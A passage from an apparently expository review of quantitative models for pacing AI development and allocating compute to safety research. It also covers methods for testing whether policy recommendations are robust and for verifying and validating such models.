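In the compute allocation model, Gan reaches a different conclusion about when to do safety work. As long as the regulator can still adjust both shares, safety compute should start high relative to customer compute and then decline. Early knowledge protects against more of the danger, and customer compute becomes more valuable as the company grows and its models improve. The ratio of safety to customer compute should rise only while

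growth rate of σ > λ/A + (G/2 − r) + (μ/2) · dF/dt

The left side is the growth rate of safety productivity, σ. The first term on the right is the rate at which the remaining hazard shrinks, where λ is the current hazard and A is the hazard still ahead. The next term is the growth in the value of customer services from expanding compute (which grows at rate G), minus the discount rate r. This term is 5.5 percent a month in the baseline. The last term is the growth in value from better models, where μ measures how fast service quality rises with capability, F.

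In the baseline, model quality rises tenfold over takeoff. The value of services grows with the square root of model quality, so a given share of customer compute becomes √10, or about 3.16, times as valuable. If safety productivity also rises exponentially with capability, it must rise more than 3.16-fold to outweigh the last term. A threefold rise therefore can't reverse the advice at any point in takeoff.

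Even a tenfold rise in safety productivity may not be enough. Because capability grows slowly at first, the left side would initially exceed the last term by only about 1.4 percentage points a month. The growth of compute alone requires a gap of 5.5 percentage points, and the shrinking hazard raises that requirement.

The number 3.16 depends on unmeasured assumptions. If model quality rose fourfold instead of tenfold, safety productivity would need to rise more than twofold. If the part of safety learning that uses compute also grew with the square root of the company's total compute, the compute-growth terms would cancel. The service budget gives a unit of services the same weight at every date, whereas in growth models where a richer society values extra consumption less, society shifts resources towards safety as it grows. The baseline danger also ends with takeoff, which makes knowledge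 gained late less useful.

Gan's condition concerns the split between safety work and serving customers, while the AI Futures Project discusses the pace of capability progress, so a company could do most of its safety work early and still slow down late. But when Gan's regulator also cuts capability research, the best staged rules put most of those cuts early too. With no redeployment and the baseline service budget, there are no cuts in the last 30 percent of the capability range.

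In the companion paper on risk ceilings, Gan tests the dispute more directly by inserting a 12-month pause into the full-speed path, moving the research compute to safety during the pause, and looking for the best starting date. The table compares cases that differ in whether stronger models make safety research more productive and whether knowledge from weaker models still applies to stronger ones.

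| Safety productivity at the end of takeoff | Knowledge that survives the whole takeoff | Best start of the pause | Catastrophe risk if the pause starts at once | Catastrophe risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 100% | month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times the start | 100% | month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | 50% | month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times the start | 50% | month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

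Waiting lowers the risk noticeably only when both conditions hold, and even then by just three percentage points. With a 36-month takeoff, the best start in the last row moves to month 26.1, and waiting lowers the risk by about six points. If knowledge fades but productivity stays constant, the best start moves from month 2.1 to month 21.3, but waiting lowers the risk by only about one point. Evidence about whether safety methods transfer from one generation of models to the next would therefore help determine when to pause.

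Bostrom favours a late pause because he assumes a much larger change in the productivity of safety research. In his multiphase model, safety researchers make moderate progress until they have the final system, very rapid progress for weeks or months while they study it, and fast progress for about another year. Speeding up the earlier period can then be worthwhile because the productive one starts sooner. Bostrom also assumes that researchers can hold and test the system safely before deployment, but Gan's state risk is highest at that stage.

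The AI Futures Project also gives practical reasons to start slowing down early. Governments may change their minds, or agree only after companies have passed more dangerous milestones. Starting early would build experience and set a precedent. But an early slowdown may use up part of the US lead over China, although it could preserve the lead if American companies used the time to protect their models from theft.

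### Keeping a risk ceiling and a deadline

A regulator who instead caps monthly risk may also have to promise that development won't fall more than 12 months behind. Gan asks when a regulator can meet both limits without knowing how productive safety research is.

Gan's ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies combined, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Bringing it down to the ceiling takes ln 57, or about 4.05, units of knowledge, equivalent to halving the hazard 5.8 times.

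Putting all compute into safety gives the fastest learning, but because of diminishing returns it raises the rate only 2.74-fold, from 0.086 to 0.236 units a month. The company therefore needs at least 17.2 months to learn the required 4.05 units. It has 30 months, counting the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff and 12 months of permitted delay. If safety productivity were below 0.57 (17.2/30) of the fitted value, no policy could produce enough knowledge in time.

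This minimum depends on the ceiling and on the risk at full speed. With the AI Futures Project's example ceiling of 1 percent per company, the minimum is 0.64. If full speed carried a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the minimum would fall to 0.35. The fitted value comes from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so a regulator can't yet show that productivity is above any of these levels.

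Reaching 0.57 isn't enough to guarantee success, because a company that put all its compute into safety research would never advance. Gan therefore constructs a policy called learn-then-replay, in which the company does only safety research for the first 12 months. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then reproduce the full-speed path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. It puts the other 87.5 percent into safety research, and every capability level arrives exactly 12 months later than on the full-speed path.

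Advancing at full pace also creates step risk, which doubles the final hazard and raises the knowledge needed from 4.05 to 4.74 units. Learn-then-replay produces 4.74 units if safety productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. Under this policy, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent at that threshold and 2 percent at the fitted value. Gan's results don't establish whether any policy can keep both promises when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted value.

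Learning first works well because early knowledge keeps all its value. If half of that knowledge faded during takeoff, the policy would need 1.07 times that version's fitted productivity, and the ceiling could force a pause to start later than it otherwise should. Suppose knowledge fades, safety productivity rises threefold and the ceiling is loosened to 0.15 a month. A 12-month pause like those in the table above then satisfies both limits only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Earlier research produces too little lasting knowledge, and by month 15.8 the hazard has already reached the ceiling.

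### What the guarantee takes from customers

Customers receive no services under this form of learn-then-replay until takeoff ends in month 30. The total loss is about 129 index units, which is only 13 percent of five-year services because most of those come later.

That is still about 36 times the baseline service budget in Gan's allocation model. The 13 percent figure is based on the assumption that customers go back to receiving 45 percent of compute after takeoff. If they received 95 percent, the loss would rise to about 173 units but would be 12 percent of the larger total.

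Better evidence about safety research would greatly reduce the services lost to meet the guarantee. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, the learn-then-replay policy with the smallest loss would spend 7.5 months on safety alone. It would then give 21 percent of compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. It would lose 4.1 percent of services over five years and about half over two years. This policy leaves less margin for error, and the probability of catastrophe at the fitted productivity is 8 percent instead of 2 percent.

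Takeoff length matters more here than it did for the funding threshold. With a 36-month takeoff, learn-then-replay needs only 0.59 times the fitted productivity, but customers wait 48 months for any service and lose 43 percent of the five-year total.

### Fixing compute shares or fixing risk

A risk ceiling limits the monthly risk and lets the delay vary with how well safety research works, whereas compute floors and pauses of a set length fix when new capability arrives and let the risk vary. Gan simulates a company that continues at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, then slows just enough to stay below it and moves the freed research compute to safety. The resulting delay is 12 months at the fitted productivity of safety research, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

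A lower monthly hazard can also produce a higher total risk if it lasts long enough. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, the ceiling raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 95 percent, while compute floors lower it to 60 percent.

In the next table, Gan adjusts each rule to always use 12 months of delay. The risk at full speed is 75 percent in every row.

| Safety research | Compute floors | Pause with safety research | Ceiling | Age limit |
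|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16% | 20% | 65% | 68% |
| Half as productive | 40% | 40% | 96% | 81% |
| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | 16% | 26% | 99% | 68% |
| Three times as productive by the end of takeoff | 12% | 20% | 10% | 56% |
| Productivity also grows with total compute | 4% | 7% | 1% | 39% |

The ceiling is close to the worst rule in the first three rows and the best in the last two. Most of the delay it causes comes near the end of takeoff, which is valuable if researchers learn fastest then and dangerous if they learn little. Compute floors and the pause lower the risk in every row, so they are safer choices for a regulator who doesn't know which row's assumptions are true.

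The comparison also depends on what Gan holds constant. In these tests, he rescales the danger so that full speed always carries a 75 percent risk. With safety research at half its fitted productivity, the original ceiling raises that risk by about 7 percentage points. If he leaves the underlying danger unchanged, the lower productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent, and the ceiling reduces it to 88.1 percent. The ceiling misses the 12-month deadline in both cases.

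The ceiling performs poorly largely because of how the simulated company complies. At the fitted productivity, a company that waits until it reaches the ceiling has a 65 percent probability of catastrophe, while one that follows learn-then-replay meets the same ceiling with a probability of 2 percent. A company could meet both the ceiling and the deadline and still face a 77 percent probability of catastrophe, because that is the cumulative risk from a hazard of 0.0492 a month over 30 months.

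The AI Futures Project recognises a related weakness in its proposed risk cap: companies may keep near-term risk low without doing enough long-run safety research. It still values the cap because a company could comply by using safer designs or withdrawing a misaligned model, options that Gan's simulated company lacks. A regulator could require a minimum safety share early in takeoff and add a risk cap later. A limit on cumulative hazard would bound the total probability directly, but Gan notes that companies would still need enough time to produce the necessary safety knowledge.

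## Methods for testing whether a recommendation is robust

Gan's comparison of pacing rules covered only five sets of assumptions about safety research. To test whether a recommendation holds under other assumptions, a modeller has to decide which assumptions to vary, whether to vary them together, and which output to measure.

*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina et al., 2019) distinguishes two tasks that modellers often confuse. Uncertainty analysis measures how widely a model's output varies when its inputs vary, and sensitivity analysis traces that variation to particular inputs. For a policy recommendation, the variation that matters is a change in which policy ranks first.

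### Switch points and one-at-a-time tests

To find a switch point, a modeller compares the risk R that remains under two policies, A and B, for each value θ of an assumption:

D(θ) = R_B(θ) − R_A(θ)

Policy A ranks first when D is positive, and the switch point is the value of θ at which D is zero. The modeller solves for that value while holding the other assumptions at their original values, then checks whether it falls within the plausible range. If the policies have adjustable settings, such as a share of compute, the modeller should re-optimize each policy's settings at every value of θ. Otherwise a policy can rank lower just because its settings were chosen for the original value of θ.

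In the invented example of two safety sources, A removes 4 units of risk at a cost of 2, and B removes 5 units at a cost of 3. Changing only one of these numbers puts B first if the change is large enough, which takes 17 to 20 percent depending on the number. A therefore stays ahead in all eight runs of a one-at-a-time test that raises and lowers each number by 10 percent.

But errors can occur together. A's rate of risk removal is 1.2 times B's, so if all four numbers move against A by a fraction x, the two sources tie when

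1.2 × ((1 − x)/(1 + x))² = 1

The solution is about 0.046, so errors of less than 5 percent in every number can reverse the recommendation. If each number is equally likely to lie anywhere within 10 percent of its original value, B ranks first in about 6 percent of cases. The one-at-a-time test would find none of these cases.

Changing one input at a time covers a smaller share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) shows this geometrically. With three inputs, the possible combinations form a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so every tested point lies within the sphere that just fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere fills about 0.25 percent of the space.

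Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and judged that 42 percent failed to explore the combinations of inputs properly. Tests that change one input at a time are adequate for linear models, but only 7 percent of the papers clearly used a linear model. The reviewers suggest that modellers like these tests partly because any change in the output must come from the input they changed. Modellers may also avoid changing inputs jointly because an honest joint test could produce an inconveniently wide range of results.

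### Two changes in Jones's equation

Jones's one-at-a-time tests always recommended more than 5 percent of GDP, but two of the changes together can bring the recommendation to zero. In Jones's equation as published, which counts only one year of cost, the best share of GDP, s, satisfies

e^(ks) / (1 − s)² = k · φδ₀ · 122, where k = −10 · ln(1 − ξ)

In the baseline, the removable share of the risk (φ) and the effectiveness of spending (ξ) are both 0.5 and the initial risk (δ₀) is 1 percent, which gives 15.8 percent of GDP. The two changes work as follows:

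- Halving the risk to 0.5 percent leaves k at 6.93. The right side is 6.93 × 0.0025 × 122, or about 2.11, and the left side reaches that value when s is 0.083.
- Lowering effectiveness to 0.2 reduces k to 2.23. The right side is 2.23 × 0.005 × 122, or about 1.36, which gives an s of 0.072.
- With both changes, the right side is 2.23 × 0.0025 × 122, or about 0.68. The left side is already 1 when s is zero and only rises from there, so the best choice is to spend nothing.

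Someone who had only the one-at-a-time results might try to combine them. Subtracting both reductions from 15.8 percent gives about zero, which is correct by luck. Multiplying the proportional reductions gives 3.8 percent, which is wrong. Solving the equation at other levels of risk shows why no simple rule works:

| Initial risk | Best spending if effectiveness is 0.5 | Best spending if effectiveness is 0.2 |
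|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 7.2% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| 5% | 32.6% | 40.1% |

Lower effectiveness makes the first dollar of safety spending less useful, but it also leaves more removable risk for later dollars to reduce. It may therefore make the first dollar not worth spending when the risk is small, but it raises the amount society should spend when the risk is 5 percent. Effectiveness and risk interact, meaning that the effect of one on the recommendation depends on the value of the other.

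Interactions also make the switch point for one parameter depend on the value of another, so the switch points form a curve. Spending becomes worthwhile at an effectiveness of about 0.28 if the risk is 0.5 percent, 0.15 if it is 1 percent, and 0.08 if it is 2 percent.

### Sampling many assumptions together

In Monte Carlo sampling, the modeller assigns a probability distribution to each uncertain input, draws a value at random from each distribution, finds the best policy for that combination, and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which each policy ranks first shows how often the recommendation changes.

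With N independent draws, the standard error of a share p is √(p(1 − p)/N). In Jones's simulation, 33.1 percent of the 10 million draws gave zero spending, with a standard error of about 0.015 percentage points. With 1,000 draws it would be 1.5 points. The standard error measures only sampling error, though. Different input ranges could change the 33.1 percent much more, and extra draws from the same ranges would not reveal that.

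Latin-hypercube sampling covers the ranges with fewer runs. For n runs, the modeller divides each input's range into n equally likely intervals and draws one value from each. The modeller then shuffles each input's values separately and uses the first value of every input for the first run, the second values for the second run, and so on. This ensures that every input takes low, middle and high values, whereas a small random sample can miss part of a range.

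In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) used this method to study regulation. The simulated firms learn from experience how close to a legal limit they can operate, and making the rules machine-readable helps them find the limit. The design had 96 combinations of seven inputs, including how readily firms copy competitors and how strongly the regulator reacts to actual harm. Each combination ran three times with different random numbers, for 288 runs in total. A full grid with three values of each input would have needed 2,187 combinations.

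Machine-readability had the largest effect on the share of firms operating just inside the limit. Its standardised coefficient was 0.78, so a rise of one standard deviation in machine-readability goes with a rise of 0.78 standard deviations in that share. If the inputs vary independently, machine-readability alone explains roughly 61 percent of the variance, which is the square of the coefficient. A linear equation with all seven inputs explained 75 percent, and interactions and curved effects may account for some of the rest.

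Sampling tests only the assumptions that the modeller chooses to vary. Xufeng He separately changed the definition of "just inside the limit". With the original margin of 0.045, a regime designed to discourage gaming lowered the share of firms near the limit by 3.2 percentage points. With a margin of 0.08, the regime raised the share by 0.1 points, because the wider margin also included firms that were complying comfortably. The regime also reduced harm to consumers, and that result doesn't depend on the margin, so harm is the safer basis for recommending the regime.

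### Variance in risk and changes in advice

A common way to rank uncertain inputs is by how much of the output's variance they explain. For an output Y and an input X_i, the first-order Sobol index is

S_i = V[E(Y | X_i)] / V(Y)

E is an average and V is a variance. The modeller fixes X_i at each of several values in turn, averages the output over all the other inputs, and measures how much these averages vary. If the inputs are independent, the index is the fraction of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of X_i.

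The total index also includes the input's interactions:

S_Ti = E[V(Y | all inputs except X_i)] / V(Y)

The total index of an input X_i is the fraction of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if someone learned the value of every input except X_i. An input has no effect on the output if its total index is zero, but it may have a large effect even if its first-order index is zero.

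For example, suppose that in Jones's equation the risk is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent, and effectiveness is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.2. Average spending is 24.2 percent of GDP at the higher effectiveness and 23.7 percent at the lower, so effectiveness has a first-order index below 0.001. Its total index is about 0.10, because lower effectiveness reduces spending at one risk level and raises it at the other.

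Either index can mislead a policymaker if Y is the predicted risk. In the invented example, suppose the initial risk lies anywhere between 10 and 20 units, B's cost lies anywhere between 2 and 3, and the decision-maker spends a budget of 2 on the better source. The initial risk then explains about 99 percent of the variance in the remaining risk, and B's cost explains about 1 percent. But of these two inputs, only B's cost affects which source is better, so if Y is instead the choice of source, B's cost has an index of 1 and the initial risk has an index of zero. A research programme guided by the first set of indices would study the initial risk, which would not help the policymaker choose between the sources.

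The same is true of Gan's model, where the assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed has a huge effect on the predicted risk but none on the funding threshold. Saltelli and colleagues advise modellers to focus a sensitivity analysis on the question the model is used to answer, since an input can matter a lot for one output and little for another.

For a yes-or-no recommendation, the total index has a convenient form. If the answer is yes with probability p, then

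S_Ti = P(flip) / (2p(1 − p))

P(flip) is the probability that drawing a new value of X_i, with the other inputs fixed, reverses the answer. Suppose the question is whether society should spend anything in Jones's model. The risk is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1 percent, and effectiveness is again 0.5 or 0.2. Spending is worthwhile in three of the four combinations. A new draw of the risk reverses the answer a quarter of the time, so its total index is 0.25/0.375, or two thirds. Its first-order index is only one third. The flip probability may be the most useful of these measures for a regulator, because it shows how often an error in one input would change the advice.

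### What to hold fixed

Varying an input in a calibrated model can also break the calibration. If the productivity of safety research is lower than Gan's fitted value, for example, the model can no longer reproduce both the 75 percent risk at full speed and the 40 percent risk after a 12-month pause.

Gan tested the recommendation's robustness in two ways. First, he changed the judgment about how much a pause would lower the risk, and refitted the model so that full speed still carried a 75 percent risk. The funding threshold was 64.5 percent if the pause lowered the risk to 30 percent, and 62.0 percent if it lowered the risk only to 50 percent. Both are close to the baseline of 63.5 percent.

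In the other test, Gan kept the hazard function fixed and reduced safety productivity directly. The threshold fell to 54.3 percent at a quarter of the baseline productivity and to 38.2 percent at a tenth. Because 38.2 percent is below 45 percent, customers should then give up the compute even with no redeployment. The recommendation reverses once productivity falls below 13.6 percent of the baseline, because slowing research then adds a lot of exposure while producing little knowledge.

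Most of the difference between the results with and without refitting comes from the range of the tests rather than from refitting itself. Pause judgments of 30 and 50 percent correspond to 1.36 and 0.70 times the baseline productivity, a much narrower range than the direct test covered. A tenth of the baseline productivity corresponds to a judgment that the pause would lower the risk from 75 to only about 72 percent. Gan doesn't report a refitted result for that case, but the model's equations give a threshold of about 36 percent, so the advice reverses with refitting too.

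Refitting has a much larger effect on predicted risk, which differs between 93.5 and 75 percent at half the baseline productivity. The fixed version is suited to asking what happens if the danger is the same but safety research is weaker. If experts agree on the danger at full speed but disagree about what a pause would achieve, the refitted version is more suitable. In either case, a modeller should report the range of the underlying parameter, since it can be narrower than a 20-point range of judgments suggests.

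### Robust decisions and scenario discovery

The methods described so far start with a recommendation and look for conditions that reverse it. Robust decision making uses those conditions to improve the policy. It suits problems in which experts can't agree on probabilities. Analysts use it to look for a policy that does reasonably well across many futures instead of the best policy for one forecast. Lempert, Groves and colleagues set out the method in *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* (2006). Analysts propose candidate policies, test them in many simulated futures, identify the groups of futures in which each policy fails, and assess the tradeoffs of hedging against those failures. They can then revise the candidates and repeat the process.

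Scenario discovery describes the conditions in which a policy tends to fail. The analyst first defines failure, for example as a risk above some limit or a result much worse than the best policy's. The analyst then uses a statistical search to look for ranges of a few inputs that contain most of the failures and few of the successes. *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) applied this approach to water management in California. The resulting scenarios describe conditions that affect the choice of policy, whereas planners who write scenarios by hand may choose conditions that make a good story but wouldn't change the decision.

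Two measures describe a scenario's quality. Coverage is the share of all failures that it includes, and density is the share of its cases that are failures. They usually conflict. Suppose a policymaker plans to spend money on safety and counts the plan as a failure whenever Jones's published equation recommends spending nothing. Let the risk vary evenly from 0 to 2 percent and effectiveness from 0 to 0.99, with the other inputs at their baseline values:

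| Scenario | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Risk below 0.5% | 57% | 56% |
| Risk below 0.5% and effectiveness below 0.3 | 31% | More than 99% |

The second scenario reliably predicts failure, but more than two thirds of the failures fall outside it. The first includes more of the failures, but also many cases in which the recommendation holds. Jones mapped combinations of inputs and reached a similar description, concluding that the cases against spending are essentially those in which risk is low and the way of reducing it is ineffective.

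The regulator in Gan's model doesn't know whether customers will be able to use freed compute, but it can hedge by taking all the extra safety compute from customers. With no redeployment and the baseline values, the best twelve-stage rule that does this gives up only 0.9 percentage points of risk reduction.

Robust decision making still requires judgment. The analyst chooses the range of futures and the definition of failure, and a policy can look fragile only because the analyst sampled many futures in which it does badly. Counting the futures in which a policy succeeds gives each sampled future equal weight, which implicitly treats them as equally likely.

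### Minimax regret

Minimax regret needs no probabilities for the futures. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy for the conditions that turn out to hold. If R(d, θ) is the risk under policy d in future θ, the minimax-regret rule chooses the policy that minimises

max over θ of [R(d, θ) − min over d′ of R(d′, θ)]

Gan's earlier comparison of pacing rules, in which every rule uses 12 months of delay, gives these regrets in percentage points:

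| Safety research | Compute floors | Pause with safety research | Ceiling | Age limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 4 | 49 | 52 |
| Half as productive | 0 | 0 | 56 | 41 |
| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | 0 | 10 | 83 | 52 |
| Three times as productive by the end of takeoff | 2 | 10 | 0 | 46 |
| Productivity also grows with total compute | 3 | 6 | 0 | 38 |
| Largest regret | 3 | 10 | 83 | 52 |

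Compute floors have the smallest maximum regret, at 3 points. A regulator who only wanted to minimise worst-case risk couldn't choose between the floors and the pause, because that risk is 40 percent for both. The floors have lower maximum regret because regret also includes what the regulator gives up in better conditions.

One weakness of minimax regret is that a single extreme future can determine the choice, however unlikely that future is. Another is that regret depends on which policies are compared, since adding a policy that outperforms the rest in one future raises the regret of all the others in that future.

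### A test with 13 safety technologies

Gan applied minimax regret to the compute allocation model. The regulator must choose constant shares of compute before learning how safety research works. Besides the baseline, the test includes nine technologies that each change one assumption:

- Safety productivity is a quarter, half or one and a half times the baseline.
- Productivity triples during takeoff.
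- Half of early knowledge loses its value by the end.
- Safety research becomes more productive as total compute grows.
- Safety work also advances capability, with a fifth of the effect of the same compute in capability research.
- Danger continues after takeoff at a quarter of its final level, or at its full final level.

Three more technologies combine several of these changes. The hazard function stays fixed throughout. For each technology, Gan computed the risk of 11,804 combinations of shares, varying the research and safety shares in steps of half a percentage point. The chosen rule had to meet the service budget and the 12-month deadline in all 13 technologies.

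With full redeployment and the baseline service budget, the chosen rule puts 50 percent of compute into capability research and 14.5 percent into safety research, and gives customers the rest. In the ten technologies in which safety work doesn't advance capability, its regret is zero, so the regulator would choose the same rule from the grid after learning the truth. With no redeployment, the chosen rule cuts research to 41 percent, and its regret in those ten technologies is at most 0.15 points. Across all the service budgets Gan tested, the largest regret in those technologies is 0.28 points.

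Regret is small in these cases because the technology doesn't affect the pace of development or the services that customers lose. The regulator therefore knows in advance which rules fit the budget, and the ranking of those rules hardly changes.

Spillover from safety work to capability changes which rules are feasible for the regulator, because extra safety research brings better models sooner and customers lose fewer services. An informed regulator would respond by choosing a rule with more safety research, but an uninformed one can't count on the smaller loss of services. With full redeployment, regret is 5.44 points when spillover is the only change and 5.90 points when safety research also benefits from growing compute. It is only 0.24 points when spillover is combined with weak and fading safety knowledge, since additional safety research would achieve little.

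These results cover a narrow range of assumptions. All 13 technologies keep safety productivity above the level at which the no-redeployment advice reverses, so the test does not cover a reversal that Gan found elsewhere. The technologies also share the same customer demand assumptions and continuation. With no redeployment, the hedge of taking compute only from customers has a worst regret of 8.92 points.

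The grid also excludes some better rules. In the baseline technology, the chosen rule has zero regret and a 58.05 percent risk of catastrophe. A safety share of 14.77 percent, between two grid points, lowers the risk to 57.68 percent. This 0.37-point improvement is larger than any regret in the ten technologies without spillover. Letting the shares change during takeoff would lower the baseline risk by about 7 points, so in the baseline, keeping the shares constant adds more risk than not knowing the technology.

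A rule can have low regret and still leave a high risk of catastrophe. If danger continues at full strength after takeoff, the chosen rule has zero regret but leaves a 99.25 percent probability of catastrophe. When risk is this high, large cuts in hazard barely change that probability, so the rules could rank differently if regret were measured in hazard instead of probability, as Gan notes.

### Which uncertainty to reduce first

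A regulator with time to collect evidence needs to know which evidence could improve the decision. *The future of sensitivity analysis*, a position paper, lists assessing the worth of new data as one purpose of sensitivity analysis and supporting decisions as another. Value of information connects the two. If the futures have probabilities, the value of learning the truth before choosing is

min over d of E[R(d, θ)] − E[min over d of R(d, θ)]

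The first term is the average risk when the regulator must choose one policy for all futures, and the second is the average risk when the regulator can choose after learning which future holds. The difference is zero if the same policy is best in every future, however much the risk varies between futures.

Suppose B's cost in the invented example is equally likely to be 2.4 or 3, and the budget is 2. Source A removes 4 units, while B removes 4.17 at the lower cost and 3.33 at the higher. Without more evidence, the decision-maker should choose A. Learning B's cost would allow a switch to B half of the time, raising the average removed to 4.08. The information is worth only 0.08 units because B removes only slightly more than A even at the lower cost. If the cost is instead equally likely to be 2 or 3, the information is worth about 0.33 units. Learning the initial risk is worth nothing in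 either case.

Gan uses worst regret instead of an average. With full redeployment and the baseline budget, learning whether safety work advances capability would reduce the worst regret from 5.90 points to zero, while learning whether safety productivity is weak would not reduce it. This favours measuring that spillover first, although Gan assumes the measurement is free and perfectly accurate.

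The value of a measurement depends on the decision it informs, so the order could be different for another decision. A regulator who wants to promise both a risk ceiling and a development deadline has to know safety productivity, because it determines whether a company can meet both.

### Policies that a search may miss

All of these tests assume that the modeller has found the best version of each policy. A numerical search usually starts from a guess and improves it step by step, so it can stop at a local optimum, a setting that beats its neighbours but not every alternative. If this happens for one policy but not another, the model can rank the wrong one first. Houlden's original growth-model code, for example, stopped at local optima and missed worthwhile pauses.

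Gan searched from several starting points and compared the results. He used eight starts for each two-stage rule, and in every case at least six led to the same best rule. For rules with six or twelve stages he used three starts, and at least two agreed. Agreement is reassuring but doesn't prove the rule is the best, because every start could lead to the same local optimum.

A modeller can also allow more flexible policies and see whether the result keeps improving. When customers fund all the extra safety research, the risk falls from 57.68 percent with constant shares to 52.14 percent with two stages, 51.14 percent with six and 51.01 percent with twelve. Using 16 or 24 stages changed the risk by at most 0.06 points, which suggests that adding more would help little. Differences smaller than that carry little information, so the 0.002-point reduction in risk from also cutting research under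 full redeployment doesn't show that a cut is worthwhile.

In some models, the modeller can use a bound to show that policy A ranks above policy B without finding the best version of either. The modeller drops one of the constraints on B and solves the easier problem exactly to find the minimum risk. That minimum is a lower bound, because no version of B that obeys the constraint can have a lower risk. If the modeller has found a version of A with a risk below the bound, A ranks first.

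## Checking models against code, evidence and one another

Even if policy A provably outranks policy B in a model, A may not be the better policy in the world, because the code may solve the equations incorrectly or the equations may describe the world badly. Verification checks that the mathematics and code do what the modeller intends, and validation checks that the model represents the world well enough for its use. Calibration does neither, though a well-calibrated model can appear to have passed a test.

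### Checking the mathematics and the code

The easiest check is to change the model's units. Gan's hazard equation adds state risk, which is a rate per month, to step risk, which is the danger per unit of capability multiplied by the capability gained per month. Both terms are monthly rates, so rewriting the model in years must not change the probability of catastrophe. The same kind of check reveals the unit error in Cook and Corlouer's funder model.

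Gan sets the starting amount of compute to 1, which is also an arbitrary choice of unit. Setting it to 2 and refitting the speed of research multiplies the value of all services by √2. A service budget of 11.5 percent still gives the same advice, but a budget written as 3.61 index units would fall to about 8 percent of takeoff services.

Limiting cases are extreme settings in which the modeller knows the right answer before running the code. Suppose safety research produces no knowledge, however much compute it gets. Moving compute from customers to safety then has no effect on the danger. Moving it from capability research raises the hazard, because the company spends longer at each capability level and learns nothing in the extra time. Gan proves this for constant shares, along with a result for the case in which all danger is step risk. Together with a third case that follows from the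 same equations, they give a simple test for the code:

| Assumptions | Effect on hazard of moving compute from customers to safety | Effect on hazard of moving compute from research to safety |
|---|---|---|
| No learning, some state risk | none | rises |
| Learning grows with safety compute, only step risk | falls | falls at least as much |
| No learning, only step risk | none | none |

The size of the effect in the first row is also easy to calculate. If full speed carries a 75 percent risk and nobody learns anything, moving half of the research compute to safety raises the risk to about 77 percent. This result doesn't cover early pauses, which can lower the risk even without learning. A tester who expected every slowdown to raise the risk would therefore see a bug in correct code.

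Modellers can also check a formula against a simulation. In Gan's model, the delay caused by taking one unit of compute share from research is

(1 − e^(−γT))/(G·x)

T is the 18-month takeoff, G is the growth rate of compute (0.1155 a month), γ is half of G, and x is the research share of 0.5. The formula gives 11.19 months per unit, or 0.1119 months per percentage point. Solving the model with research shares of 49 and 51 percent puts the end of takeoff at months 18.113 and 17.889. That is a difference of 0.112 months per percentage point, which agrees with the formula. Gan made the same comparison for the formulas behind the funding threshold and found relative errors of at most two parts in ten million.

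Another check is solving the same equations by a different method. Gan's main code adds up hazard over capability levels. A second solver steps through calendar time, and its cumulative hazards for the six- and twelve-stage rules differ from the originals by less than one part in ten million. Gan also recalculated all 11,804 rules in the test of uncertain safety technologies with coarser steps. The chosen rules stayed the same, and probabilities moved by at most 0.017 percentage points. The numerical errors are therefore much smaller than most of the differences between policies.

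These checks aren't fully independent, because Claude helped Gan with both the algebra and the simulation code. If either misunderstood what a term should represent, the formula and both solvers could give the same wrong answer. A stronger test would be for a second team to write its own code from the published equations. Gan's paper links to a page that runs the model in a browser, where readers can try other inputs. The note that introduces the page doesn't link to a code repository that others could use to rerun the searches for the best rules.

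### Why a good fit proves little

Gan calibrates his model by adjusting two constants to meet two risk targets, so a match is almost guaranteed. He acknowledges that the match doesn't validate the hazard functions, the division between state and step risk, or the returns to safety compute.

Gan tested very different hazard functions, varying the shares of state risk and late danger, and all of them meet both targets after refitting. Across these versions, the risk under the best constant rule that takes compute from customers ranges only from 56.7 to 59.1 percent, so the choice of hazard function has little effect on this result.

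A more serious gap is that the calibration can't determine how much extra safety compute helps, which is central to the advice. In the pause that Gan uses for the 40 percent target, safety research keeps its usual 5 percent of compute, so the target provides no information about the effect of a larger share. The model matches the target exactly, with the same fitted productivity, whether half or nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute. But the funding threshold is 63.5 percent in the first case and 116 percent in the second.

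Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz made a more general version of this argument in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994). They argued that nobody can prove a numerical model of a natural system true, because some inputs always remain unknown and different models can produce the same output. Agreement with observations can only partly confirm a model, since errors may cancel out. Gan's calibration provides even less confirmation, because its risk targets are judgments rather than observations.

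Pindyck (2013) criticised climate-economy models more harshly in *Climate Change Policy*, judging them close to useless for policy analysis. He argued that modellers have wide freedom to choose inputs such as the discount rate, that the functions linking warming to economic damage have almost no basis in theory or data, and that the models reveal little about catastrophic outcomes. Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, defended such models as useful for understanding how assumptions lead to results, even where the exact numbers are unreliable.

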